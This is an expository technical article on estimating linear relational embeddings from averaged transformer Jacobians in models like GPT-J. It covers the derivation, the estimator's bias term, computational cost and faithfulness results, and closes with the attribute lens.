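# Estimating linear relational embeddings from transformer Jacobians

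## Background: relations, hidden states and first-order approximation

A linear relational embedding (LRE) represents a relation, such as "plays the instrument", as a map from a vector for the subject (Miles Davis) to a vector for the object (trumpet). The map multiplies the subject vector by a matrix and, in some versions, adds a constant vector. Each relation has its own map. Paccanaro and Hinton introduced the technique for small collections of facts, such as family trees, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (2000). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues argued in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) that transformer language models contain approximate LREs, although nobody designed them to, and that these can be computed from a model's derivatives. These maps reproduce the model's answers well for some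 relations and hardly at all for others, and researchers still disagree about what the maps capture when they work.

A fact is usually written as a triple, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) or (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba). Hernandez and colleagues studied relations that cover facts about famous people and places, common sense (bananas are yellow), links between words, and stereotypes (the doctor is a man).

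### From "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet"

An autoregressive language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The original experiments on transformer LREs mostly used GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, 28 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the model should rank "trumpet" first.

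Suppose the prompt splits into four tokens: "Miles", "Davis", "plays", "the". The model starts by looking up a vector for each of them, a list of several thousand numbers. Every layer then adds two things to the vector at every position. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

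$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from attention, which mixes in information from the vectors at this and earlier positions, and $m$ comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. The running total $x$ is the hidden state.

Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from one position to another. Information at "Davis" can influence the prediction, which the model makes at "the", only if attention carries it there, either directly or through "plays". A position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the hidden states at "Davis" would be the same if the prompt continued with "was born in the town of" instead. In a prompt where the subject comes first, the subject's vector is therefore unaffected by the relation words after it. The relation has to enter the computation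 somewhere between that vector and the answer.

Before attention or an MLP uses a hidden state, the model passes it through layer normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Doubling the hidden state therefore makes next to no difference to the sublayer that receives it; the direction of the vector matters and its length mostly doesn't. (This will cause trouble for slopes computed from derivatives.)

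After the last layer, the decoder head normalizes the vector at "the" once more and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives about 50,000 scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The model predicts one token at a time, so when an object spans several tokens, the target is its first token, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

Now for the names. The subject state $s$ is the hidden state at the last token of the subject ("Davis") after some chosen layer. The object state $o$ is the final-layer hidden state at the last position of the prompt ("the"). The relation function $F$ is whatever the model does to get from one to the other:

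$$o = F(s, c)$$

with $c$ for the rest of the prompt. To see what sort of thing $F$ is, imagine running the prompt up to the chosen layer, overwriting the vector at "Davis" with some other vector, and letting the remaining layers run. Every vector that goes in gives an object state out. (Anything that "plays" and "the" already picked up from "Davis" in lower layers stays as it was, and counts as part of the context.) This function is very far from linear on paper. The attention weights depend on the vectors they weigh, the MLPs bend their inputs, and layer normalization divides by a quantity that itself depends on the input.

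### Enrichment: what the subject state contains

The name "Miles Davis" takes up two token positions and the model has 28 layers, so 56 vectors could be called "the model's vector for Miles Davis", not counting the initial token vectors. The choice of the last subject token comes from two studies of how models recall facts.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's token vectors, which reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its clean value. Restoring the state at the last subject token after layer 15 (out of 48) recovered 8.7 points. This is more surprising than a large effect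 right before the prediction, because it occurs early, at a token where the model has yet to process the question. Most of the effect came from MLPs, whose contributions at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token.

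That experiment locates something important but doesn't show what it is. To examine the contents, Geva and colleagues applied the decoder head to the hidden state at the last subject token, took the 50 top-scoring tokens, and counted how many appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Joe Montana, the tokens from GPT-J's state after layer 22 include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share of such related tokens is only 11.5% in GPT-J and 4.1% in GPT-2 for the average of the subject's initial token vectors, but it rises through the layers to nearly 50%, a process they named enrichment. Zeroing out ten consecutive early MLPs at the last subject token in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing out attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. They concede that the decoder head is only a rough instrument for vectors from early layers, but the low starting point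 and steady rise are hard to attribute to that alone.

Hernandez and colleagues read $s$ at the last subject token because it is the only subject position that can attend to all the others. In "Miles Davis", the model can combine the two names at "Davis", but at "Miles" it can't determine which Miles is meant. Hernandez and colleagues describe $s$ as holding, by about halfway through the model, everything the model needs to answer a question about the subject.

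Geva and colleagues also blocked attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it to the relation words cut the probability by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, so the last position seems to receive the relation first and then use it to query the subject. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, some attention update to the last position had the final answer as its top token. In the subject's vector at that point, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average. To answer "trumpet", the model has to select it from everything it has stored about Miles Davis, including his birthplace (Alton, Illinois). $F$ makes this selection, and the LRE hypothesis is that for many relations a matrix and a constant can do it nearly as well.

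*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can answer questions about $N$ subjects and $R$ relations with vectors of only $6R\log N + 1$ dimensions. In the construction, each subject's vector has one block per relation, which holds the answer for that relation, and a small MLP selects the right block. For a fixed relation, selecting a block is multiplication by a matrix. Models trained on synthetic facts in the paper learned subject vectors close to sums of attribute vectors. This is a toy setting, and the evidence from pretrained models is preliminary, but the result shows one way in which a nonlinear network could come to contain a linear readout for each relation.

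Later studies mostly support the enrichment account but revise which component adds the facts to the subject state. In GPT-J, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) confirmed the role of MLPs at the last subject token. It also found a strong effect of the first attention layers there, probably because GPT-J assembles a name from its pieces in those layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the same MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen-based models early attention contributed more than the MLPs. This difference hardly matters for an LRE as long as the facts have reached the subject state. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) also supports the earlier findings on the order of events at the last position, reporting that in four architectures relation information takes effect there in the middle layers and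 information about the particular subject only in late ones. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, write that such studies converge on the view that the model attaches facts to the subject before it processes the relation.

### Jacobians and first-order approximation

How does one get a matrix out of $F$? The method is the one that gives the tangent to a curve. Take $f(x) = x^2$ near $x_0 = 3$. The value there is 9 and the slope is 6, so

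$$f(x) \approx 9 + 6(x - 3) = 6x - 9$$

At $x = 3.1$ this gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. At $x = 5$ it gives 21 instead of 25, and at $x = 0$ it gives −9 instead of 0. The approximation is very accurate near the point where we took the derivative and gets worse with distance, faster when the function curves more.

For a function from vectors to vectors, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix $J$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial o_i / \partial s_j$, the rate at which the $i$-th number of the output changes as one nudges the $j$-th number of the input. The first-order Taylor approximation of $F$ around a particular subject state $s_0$, with the context held fixed, is then

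$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0) = Js + b, \qquad b = F(s_0) - Js_0$$

This is the same formula as before, with $J$ in place of 6 and $b$ in place of −9. Computing $J$ requires no training or new data. The Jacobian of a chain of functions is the product of their individual Jacobians, so standard automatic differentiation can compute $J$ through any number of layers between $s$ and $o$.

A map of the form $Js$ is linear: it sends the zero vector to zero and the sum of two inputs to the sum of their outputs. Adding a constant $b$ makes the map affine, and both properties fail unless $b$ is zero. For example, the graph of $6x - 9$ is a straight line, but doubling $x$ doesn't double the result. The literature often calls both kinds of map "linear". The difference matters here because $b$ is the same for every subject. It can push the output towards trumpets and guitars for all of them, but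 only the matrix term $Js$ can make the output for Miles Davis differ from the output for Carol Jantsch.

Calculus guarantees a good approximation only in what the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls an infinitesimal neighborhood of $s_0$. The hidden states for Miles Davis and Carol Jantsch are not that close, so Taylor's theorem doesn't guarantee that a Jacobian taken at one musician gives the right instrument for the other. If it does, that's a fact about this model and this relation. If $F$ were exactly affine over all musicians, its Jacobian would be the same at every one of them, and a single musician would be enough to find the map. Real Jacobians differ between subjects, which is why Hernandez and colleagues average over several.

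### Linear relational embeddings before language models

Paccanaro and Hinton worked only from triples of arbitrary symbols, without a language model or its derivatives, and their goal was to fill in missing triples. They represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a square matrix. The system had to learn both so that multiplying the first concept's vector by the relation's matrix gave a vector closer to the right answer than to any other concept.

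Their simplest example is arithmetic modulo 10, with the digits as concepts and operations such as "+3" as relations. One can solve it by hand in two dimensions by placing the ten digits around a circle at steps of 36 degrees and making "+3" a rotation by 108 degrees. This rotation takes the digit 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. Trained on 70 of the 90 possible triples, the system found an equivalent solution and got the other 20 right. Its circle had the digits in a different order, with "+1" as a rotation by about −108 degrees and "+3" by about 36.

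The training objective needed some care. The obvious choice is to minimize the squared distance between $R \cdot a$ (the relation's matrix times the first concept's vector) and the correct answer $b$, here a concept's vector and not a bias. This fails, since the system can get a perfect score by shrinking every vector to zero. So they maximized the log probability of the right answer in competition with all the concept vectors $v_i$. For a triple with a single correct answer, this is

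$$\log \frac{e^{-\lVert R \cdot a - b\rVert^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert R \cdot a - v_i\rVert^2}}$$

which rewards closeness to the right vector and distance from the wrong ones.

On a harder task, two family trees with 24 people, 12 relations and 112 triples, three dimensions were enough. The system answered everything correctly after training without 12 triples, even when those included both triples about Colin's aunts. Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* reports that Hinton's 1986 neural network typically made one or two errors with only four triples missing. On a larger, real family tree, most of the mistakes occurred because the matrix for "brother of" behaved like "son of the parents of", so men came out as their own brothers.

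In the older system, the vectors and matrices are learned together, and the vectors adjust until matrices fit them, so linearity is a design decision. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues instead obtained the map by differentiating a trained model, GPT-J. Training on next-token prediction had already set its vectors, and that training does not require relations to be linear. The method can therefore fail, and it does for some relations.

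*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that the transformer version also adds a bias and a scale factor to the original map. Paccanaro and Hinton's matrices map concepts to concepts in one shared space, so the output of one relation can serve as the input of the next. The transformer version instead maps a middle-layer state at the subject to a different kind of vector, the final-layer state from which the model predicts a token. The older system was also meant to produce the true answer, whereas a map taken from a language model is meant to reproduce the model's own answer. If GPT-J incorrectly answered that Miles Davis played the saxophone, a perfect map would give the same answer.

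## How the map is estimated from averaged Jacobians

Since Jacobians differ from one musician to the next, Hernandez and colleagues take one at each of several musicians and average the results.

### The procedure

The method needs a list of facts and a prompt template for the relation, such as "[subject] plays the". It then goes as follows.

1. Draw eight facts at random from those that the model gets right. Their subjects are the reference subjects.
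2. Write one prompt for each reference subject, with the other seven facts as worked examples. For Miles Davis, the prompt has seven sentences like "Carol Jantsch plays the tuba" and "Cat Stevens plays the guitar", and ends with "Miles Davis plays the".
3. Run the model on the prompt. Record the subject state $s_i$ (at "Davis", after the chosen layer) and the object state $F(s_i, c_i)$ (at the final "the"), where $c_i$ is the rest of that prompt.
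4. Compute the Jacobian $J_i$ of the object state with respect to the subject state.
5. Subtract to get the remainder $F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i$, the part of the object state that the matrix doesn't account for.
6. Average the eight matrices into $W$ and the eight remainders into $b$.

In symbols, with $n = 8$:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\bigr), \qquad J_i = \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right|_{(s_i,\, c_i)}$$

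The finished map is $\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$, where the scale factor $\beta$ corrects for an estimated slope that is too small. To use it on a new musician, one runs the model up to the chosen layer, applies the map to the subject state $s$, and passes the result directly to the decoder head, skipping the layers in between.

The derivative in step 4 covers every route from "Davis" to the last position above the chosen layer, including the detour through "plays".

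With $\beta$ set to 1, the same map has a second form, which Rohweder and colleagues write out and which is easier to picture:

$$Ws + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[F(s_i, c_i) + J_i(s - s_i)\bigr]$$

Each term in the sum is the tangent approximation at one reference subject, so the prediction for a new musician is the average of eight predictions. Each starts from the model's output for one known musician and corrects it for how the new musician differs.

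Hernandez and colleagues include worked examples in the prompt to make the model more likely to give the object than some other plausible token. "Miles Davis plays the", for instance, has plenty of sensible continuations that aren't instruments. In a prompt that starts with the subject, the relation can't influence the subject state. But when seven sentences about instruments come first, "Davis" can attend to all of them, and its vector might already be shifted towards instruments before the model reaches "plays". To check this, they applied the estimated map to subject states from prompts that contained only the subject's name. The map did about as well on these. The Jacobians still came from prompts with examples, so the test only addresses the concern about the subject states.

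Each of the eight prompts leaves out a different fact, so the eight Jacobians strictly belong to eight slightly different functions. Rohweder and colleagues avoid this by splitting the facts into three groups, with eight used as worked examples, another eight as reference subjects and the rest for testing. Each map then needs sixteen facts instead of eight, which leaves only eight of the 24 countries in the capital-city relation for testing.

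*TensorLens* (2026) expresses the whole transformer's computation on a given input as one large tensor and averages these tensors, instead of Jacobians, over the examples of a relation. As in the original scheme, it puts the remaining examples at the start of each prompt.

### Why derivatives

In GPT-J the subject and object states each have 4,096 entries, so $W$ has more than 16 million, as Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. The object states in the eight recorded pairs supply only 32,768 numbers. Infinitely many matrices fit the pairs perfectly, so a regression on them alone would have to choose one by a rule that doesn't come from the data. The method can use so few examples because a single Jacobian supplies all 16 million entries from one prompt. It records how the output would change for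 a small change in each of the 4,096 input directions.

Hernandez and colleagues put more weight on the fact that the map needs no training. The usual way to find out what a hidden state contains is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the vector. But a probe can learn to solve the task on its own, and then its success is weak evidence about the network under study. Researchers can limit this problem by comparing with a control task or restricting the probe's training, but a map computed directly from the model's derivatives avoids it.

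A related advantage is that the Jacobian describes the model's computation and not just the statistics of its vectors. Suppose the subject state of a musician also encodes nationality, which happens to correlate with instrument among the eight examples. Suppose also that the model doesn't use nationality when it names the instrument. A regression could still use nationality to predict the instrument, but the Jacobian would be close to zero in the nationality direction, because small changes in that direction don't change the output.

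The advantage is limited because a direction that barely changes the output near the representation of Miles Davis might affect it a great deal further away. The method also still needs a grid search to choose the layer, the scale factor and, for editing, the rank of the inverse.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* notes that the Taylor step assumes only that the function has a derivative. The procedure therefore gives a $W$ and a $b$ for every relation, including those that the model handles in a thoroughly nonlinear way. The only way to tell whether the model handles a relation approximately linearly is to test the map on new subjects.

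### The assumption behind "unbiased"

Hernandez and colleagues describe their averages as an unbiased estimate. This means that if one repeatedly drew new sets of reference subjects and re-estimated the map, the estimates would average out to the right value, though any one of them could be far from it. But because $F$ isn't affine, it isn't clear what the right value is.

In an appendix, they write the relation function as an affine map plus an error that depends on the subject:

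$$F(s, c) = b + Ws + \varepsilon(s)$$

They then assume that both the error and its derivative average to zero over the subjects of the relation:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[\varepsilon(s)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_s[\varepsilon'(s)] = 0$$

Differentiating the first equation gives $F'(s, c) = W + \varepsilon'(s)$. Taking the average over subjects removes the last term, so $W$ is the average Jacobian, and the mean over eight randomly drawn subjects estimates it without bias. (So would a single Jacobian. Taking eight only makes the estimate less noisy.)

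These two conditions assume little about transformers. They hold for any differentiable $F$, however curved, if $W$ is defined as its average Jacobian over the subjects and $b$ as the constant that makes the average error zero. They specify which affine map the procedure is meant to estimate, the one with the model's average slope, and they do so even for a relation where that map is useless. The appendix also assumes that $F$ is nearly linear, so that $\varepsilon$ is small for most individual subjects. This is the substantive assumption, and averages can't establish it, because an error of +10 for half the musicians and −10 for the other half also averages to zero.

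The assumption does cause a problem for the bias. If we follow the appendix, the bias is the average of $F(s_i, c_i) - W s_i$, with the same matrix $W$ for every subject. The main formula instead subtracts $J_i s_i$, using each subject's own Jacobian. Hernandez and colleagues treat the two as equal, but in general they aren't.

### An example with two numbers

A function small enough to work through by hand shows the difference. Let the subject state have two entries, and let

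$$F(s) = (s_1 + 0.1\,s_2^2,\; s_2)$$

This is the identity apart from a slight curve in the first entry. Its Jacobian at any point is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2\,s_2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Take $(1, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ as the reference subjects.

| | At $(1, 1)$ | At $(2, -1)$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output $F(s_i)$ | $(1.1, 1)$ | $(2.1, -1)$ | $(1.6, 0)$ |
| Top row of $J_i$ | $(1, 0.2)$ | $(1, -0.2)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
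| Product $J_i s_i$ | $(1.2, 1)$ | $(2.2, -1)$ | $(1.7, 0)$ |
| Remainder $F(s_i) - J_i s_i$ | $(-0.1, 0)$ | $(-0.1, 0)$ | $(-0.1, 0)$ |

The off-diagonal slopes cancel, so $W$ is the identity matrix, and $b = (-0.1, 0)$. For a new subject at $(3, 0.5)$, the map gives $(2.9, 0.5)$. The true output is $(3.025, 0.5)$, so the error is 0.125 in the first entry.

For the first entry, the tangent at $(1, 1)$ predicts 3.0 and the tangent at $(2, -1)$ predicts 2.8, which average to 2.9. Both predictions are too low because a function that curves upwards lies above all of its tangents. An average of tangents therefore also lies below the function, however many reference subjects are used.

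The appendix uses the common $W$ in the bias. The remainders are then $(1.1, 1) - (1, 1) = (0.1, 0)$ and $(2.1, -1) - (2, -1) = (0.1, 0)$, so $b = (+0.1, 0)$, which has the same size as before but the opposite sign. The prediction for the new subject becomes $(3.1, 0.5)$, with an error of 0.075. This version is a single flat surface that has the average slope and passes through the average input and the average output, rather than an average of tangents.

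In this example the appendix's two conditions hold exactly at the reference subjects when $b$ is $+0.1$: the error there is zero, and its derivative averages to zero. So by the paper's own definition of the target, the main formula's $-0.1$ is the biased one. The gap between the two constants is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i s_i - W\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (J_i - W)(s_i - \bar{s})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average subject state. This is a covariance between Jacobians and subject states. The two formulas agree only when it vanishes, that is, when the slope at a subject has no systematic connection (of the linear kind) with where that subject lies. In the example there is such a connection, since the slope $0.2\,s_2$ grows with $s_2$. One would expect some of it in a real transformer too. Layer normalization divides by the size of the vector, which tends to make derivatives smaller at subject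 states that are longer.

Published descriptions of the bias are a bit imprecise about which constant is meant. Hernandez and colleagues say that they average the biases of the individual examples, which is the main formula, and Rohweder and colleagues do the same. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* prints the main formula but describes the bias in words as the mean difference between $W_r s$ and the object state, which sounds more like the formula in the appendix. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), which reuses the estimator with ten examples, calls the bias the mean residual, which fits either formula. Someone reimplementing the method from a verbal description could easily end up with the other constant.

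The practical effect of this is less clear. A change in $b$ shifts the output for every subject by the same vector, and the usual test depends only on which token ranks first, so a modest shift may leave the top token unchanged for most subjects.

### How many reference subjects, and which

Hernandez and colleagues used eight examples because that was the most they could fit for GPT-J on one A6000, a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. When they varied $n$, the scores for most relations started to level off after about five examples, so they suggest that fewer than eight would often be enough. For LLaMA-13B, a larger model, they used only five worked examples when checking which facts the model knew.

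The plateau is hard to interpret because, in their scheme, $n$ sets both the number of Jacobians in the average and the number of worked examples in each prompt, which is $n - 1$. Going from $n = 1$ to $n = 5$ gives a better average, but it also adds four examples to each prompt, and a prompt that makes the question clearer may well give a more useful Jacobian. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Later studies have mostly adopted a number in this range. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) uses five and cites the plateau as the reason. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* uses eight on a different dataset, with forty categories of fifty word pairs each, and fits the computation on a 24 GB card by loading the models in half precision.

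Hernandez and colleagues repeated each estimate 24 times with different random sets of reference subjects to see how much the choice mattered. For the capital-city relation, the share of test countries where the map agreed with GPT-J had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.09 across the sets, depending on the wording of the prompt. Only 16 countries remain for testing after eight are used to estimate the map, so each country changes the share by about 0.06. For superlatives of adjectives ("big", "biggest"), with about 70 test words, the standard deviation was 0.02. Some of the apparent sensitivity to the reference subjects probably comes from the small test sets.

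Rohweder and colleagues tested the bias $b$ alone. Using the open model OLMo-3-7B, they held the matrix $W$ fixed and re-estimated $b$ 500 times, each time from eight subjects drawn at random from outside the test set. Depending on the draw, the map gave the correct capital for 10 to 14 of 22 countries and the correct largest city for 10 to 12. For 24 athletes, it gave the correct sport for 21 to 23 and the correct playing position for 17 to 20. The choice of subjects for $b$ therefore hardly matters, at least for these four relations. This also makes it a little less worrying that two formulas for $b$ are in use, although a new draw of subjects changes $b$ at random and a different formula changes it systematically. The experiment did not test the stability of $W$, which was averaged over more than twenty Jacobians, not eight.

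In OLMo-7B, whether the model answered correctly for the reference subjects made no notable difference to the map's faithfulness or causality, on average across relations. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) report this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They estimated maps from eight reference subjects, each with a prompt of five worked examples, and compared sets in which the model answered all, half or none of the eight correctly. Hernandez and colleagues had assumed that the model must know the answers. The assumption seems natural, because if GPT-J doesn't know what someone plays, it's hard to see why its derivative at that person would be informative about instruments.

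Examples that the model gets wrong can still be used to estimate the map. When the model wrongly assigns the saxophone to a trumpeter, it has still computed an instrument from a subject state, presumably in the same way as for other subjects, and the Jacobian describes that computation. The model only has to identify which relation the prompt is about, and the worked examples take care of that. However, a relation could enter the comparison only if the model got enough of its facts wrong, so the relations it answers most accurately are missing. For Merullo and colleagues, the result was mainly convenient because they wanted to compare a model with earlier versions from partway through its training. They could now use the same eight subjects for every version, even though the early ones got far fewer of the answers right.

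### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

A relation like "country, capital city" is supposed to be more general than the sentence "The capital of France is". If a different sentence gave a very different map, the map would describe the sentence rather than the relation. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues tried twelve wordings across four relations, again with 24 random draws for each.

For capitals, the four wordings ranged from "The capital of {} is" to "What is the capital of {}? It is the city of", where {} stands for the subject. The agreement between map and model was 0.84 for two of them and 0.87 for the other two. Three wordings for an athlete's sport gave 0.78, 0.78 and 0.81, and two for superlatives gave 0.93 and 0.92. The largest gap was for occupations, where "{} works professionally as a" scored 0.41 and "By profession, {} is a" scored 0.46. For that relation, the standard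 deviation between draws of the eight-person reference set was 0.08 to 0.14, so the wording mattered less than the choice of people. Success at editing the model's answer varied even less between wordings, by at most 0.03.

The wording "What sport does {} play? They play" is a harder test than most because it puts part of the relation before the subject and part after it, and turns a statement into a question. Even so, the score barely changes. Hernandez and colleagues estimated and scored a new map for each wording, and they report that the maps work about equally well. This doesn't show that the maps are alike, since two wordings could in principle lead to quite different matrices with similar scores.

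### Computing the Jacobian, or avoiding it

The standard way to compute derivatives in a neural network is the backward pass, which works back through the layers from a single output number to find its derivative with respect to every entry of the input. This suits training, which minimizes a single number, but a Jacobian needs a separate pass for each output entry. The object state in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, so each Jacobian takes 4,096 backward passes, each yielding one row of the matrix. With eight reference subjects, that makes 32,768 passes for one relation at one layer. Many of them can run in parallel, but only as far as memory allows.

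Storage is a smaller problem. Christ and colleagues count about 788 million entries in the matrices for all 47 relations in the original dataset, or roughly 3 GB at four bytes per entry.

One of Valer and colleagues' main complaints about the method is its running time. In their experiments on two models with 8 and 2 billion parameters, the Jacobian estimate took about 30 minutes per relation for one layer, while they could train and check their own probe on every layer in about 40 minutes. Estimating a map at each of the larger model's 32 layers would take 16 hours per relation, so they compared the two methods only at a middle layer. They also call the Jacobian approximation crude and criticize its numerical variability. The method doesn't inherently require the 16 hours, because a backward pass from the object state to an early layer goes through all the later ones, and an implementation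 could save each layer's row of the Jacobian during that pass.

Often one doesn't need the matrix at all. To apply the map to a new subject, all that matters is the product $J_i s$ for each reference subject, a vector with 4,096 entries. Rohweder and colleagues compute such Jacobian-vector products directly, with a construction that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994. To get $Ju$ for some vector $u$, take a placeholder vector $v$ and form the inner product $\langle v, F(s) \rangle$. This is a single number, so one backward pass gives its derivative with respect to $s$, which is $J^\top v$. Now take the inner product of that with $u$:

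$$\langle J^\top v,\, u \rangle = \langle v,\, Ju \rangle$$

This is again a single number, and its derivative with respect to $v$ is $Ju$, which a second backward pass computes. The method needs the same small number of passes however many dimensions the model has.

The second pass has to differentiate through the first, which the fast attention routines that are the default in most software don't support. Rohweder and colleagues therefore had to use a slower, plain version of attention in 32-bit precision. They still estimate that reproducing their whole study, which covers seven models and much more than these maps, would take about 35 hours on a single A100 GPU.

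How much computation the trick saves depends on the number of subjects. With eight reference subjects and 16 test countries, it takes 128 products for the matrix term and eight for the bias, far fewer than the 32,768 passes needed to build the matrix. For the relation "person, mother", with almost a thousand subjects, it takes about 8,000 products. If each requires three passes, most of the saving is gone, and one might as well build the matrix and reuse it. The matrix is also more practical for inverting the map to edit the model's answer.

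## Faithfulness: how often the map reproduces the model's answer

The simplest test of a finished map is to apply it to a musician who played no part in estimating it, and to check whether its top token is also GPT-J's. Hernandez and colleagues call the share of matches faithfulness. Over $m$ test subjects it is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\,\arg\max_t D(\mathrm{LRE}(s_j))_t = \arg\max_t D(F(s_j, c_j))_t\Bigr]$$

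where $D$ is the decoder head, $t$ runs over the vocabulary, and the bracket counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The map ranks all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, not just instruments, so the probability of agreement by chance is negligible. However, only the top-ranked token counts. Suppose GPT-J gives "trumpet" a probability of 90% and the map gives it 30%, with "saxophone" at 29%. This counts as a match, but if one or two points of probability moved from "trumpet" to "saxophone" in the map's output, it would count as a miss, even though the output had barely changed.

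### The dataset

Hernandez and colleagues collected just over 11,000 facts in 47 relations. They took six of the 26 factual relations from Wikidata and the other 20 from CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues. They compiled the relations in the other categories themselves.

| Category | Example | Relations | Facts | Facts GPT-J gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | country, capital city | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 |
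| Common sense | substance, phase of matter | 8 | 374 | 219 |
| Linguistic | adjective, comparative | 6 | 806 | 507 |
| Bias | occupation, gender | 7 | 213 | 96 |

The evaluation scores the maps only on facts that GPT-J gets right, about half of the total. On those facts the model's top token is the first token of the true object, so a map that matches the model's answer is also correct. Some later studies drop this filter, so their maps can match the model's answer when it is wrong. The filter removes much more from some relations than from others. GPT-J forms the superlative of nearly every adjective on the list, but it names the mothers of only about 183 of 994 people, so the score for mothers covers only the minority of cases that the model has learned.

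### The case for near-affine decoding

Faithfulness averaged 0.59 over 46 relations, with 24 random draws of reference subjects for each, and 22 relations scored above 0.60. The average leaves out one of the bias relations, the gender associated with a university degree, because GPT-J got too few answers right to estimate a map. Scores ranged from 0.98 for comparatives ("big", "bigger") to 0.06 for company CEOs. Past tenses scored 0.95, capitals 0.88, musicians' instruments 0.59, and people's mothers 0.14.

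The high scores are hard to dismiss. For capitals, the map takes the subject state after layer 3 of 28 and replaces everything the model does above that layer, including the attention that carries information from the country to the end of the prompt. The 24 countries have 24 different capitals, so a map that ignored the country would get almost none of them right. The procedure also never fits the map to the answers.

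The result also extends beyond one dataset. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, affine maps for GPT-J averaged 95% faithfulness over 14 relations between word forms and 61% over the other relations, using the best layer for each relation. Maps for Llama-7B reached 68% on plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. On the original dataset, Hernandez and colleagues found that relations that score well in GPT-J tend to score well in other models. The rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.85 for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 for GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B.

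GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of 69 companies, but neither the Jacobian map nor any simpler linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness on this relation at any layer. Other relations with low scores also have people's names as answers, and they suspect that the model decodes such large answer sets nonlinearly. Because of these failures, they describe the linear scheme in their abstract as "heterogeneously deployed".

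### Decoding the subject state without a map

The decoder head might already rank the answer first when applied directly to the subject state, in which case the map adds nothing. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, tests this by applying the decoder head to an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. This is equivalent to using an affine map with the identity matrix and zero bias.

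The logit lens was far less faithful than the Jacobian map in the comparison by Hernandez and colleagues. One reason is that the subject state doesn't depend on the words after it, so the logit lens gives the same top token for Miles Davis's instrument and for his birthplace, and can be right about at most one of them. In the Jacobian map, the matrix and the bias specify the relation.

The Jacobian map also did better than adding a constant vector to the subject state or fitting a regression to the same eight examples. It did poorly when applied to the subject's initial token vector, before any layer had processed it. The map therefore depends on information that the early layers add to the subject's name.

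### The attribute lens

One can also apply the map to hidden states other than the one it was estimated for. Hernandez and colleagues' attribute lens applies a relation's map to the hidden state $h$ at any token and layer, then decodes the result, $D(\mathrm{LRE}(h))$. They ran GPT-J on "Bill Bradley was a", a prompt that isn't about any particular attribute. At the name, the lens for one relation shows the sport Bradley played before he became a senator, and the lens for another shows his university. The logit lens, applied to the same states, shows only guesses at the next word.

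They then tried the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J state a falsehood. In one kind, a sentence giving Oslo as the capital city of England appears twice and then begins a third time. In the other, the sentence appears once, along with an instruction to repeat it exactly. They used 11,891 prompts of each kind, all based on facts that GPT-J gets right without the misleading text. The lens reads the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, here "England".

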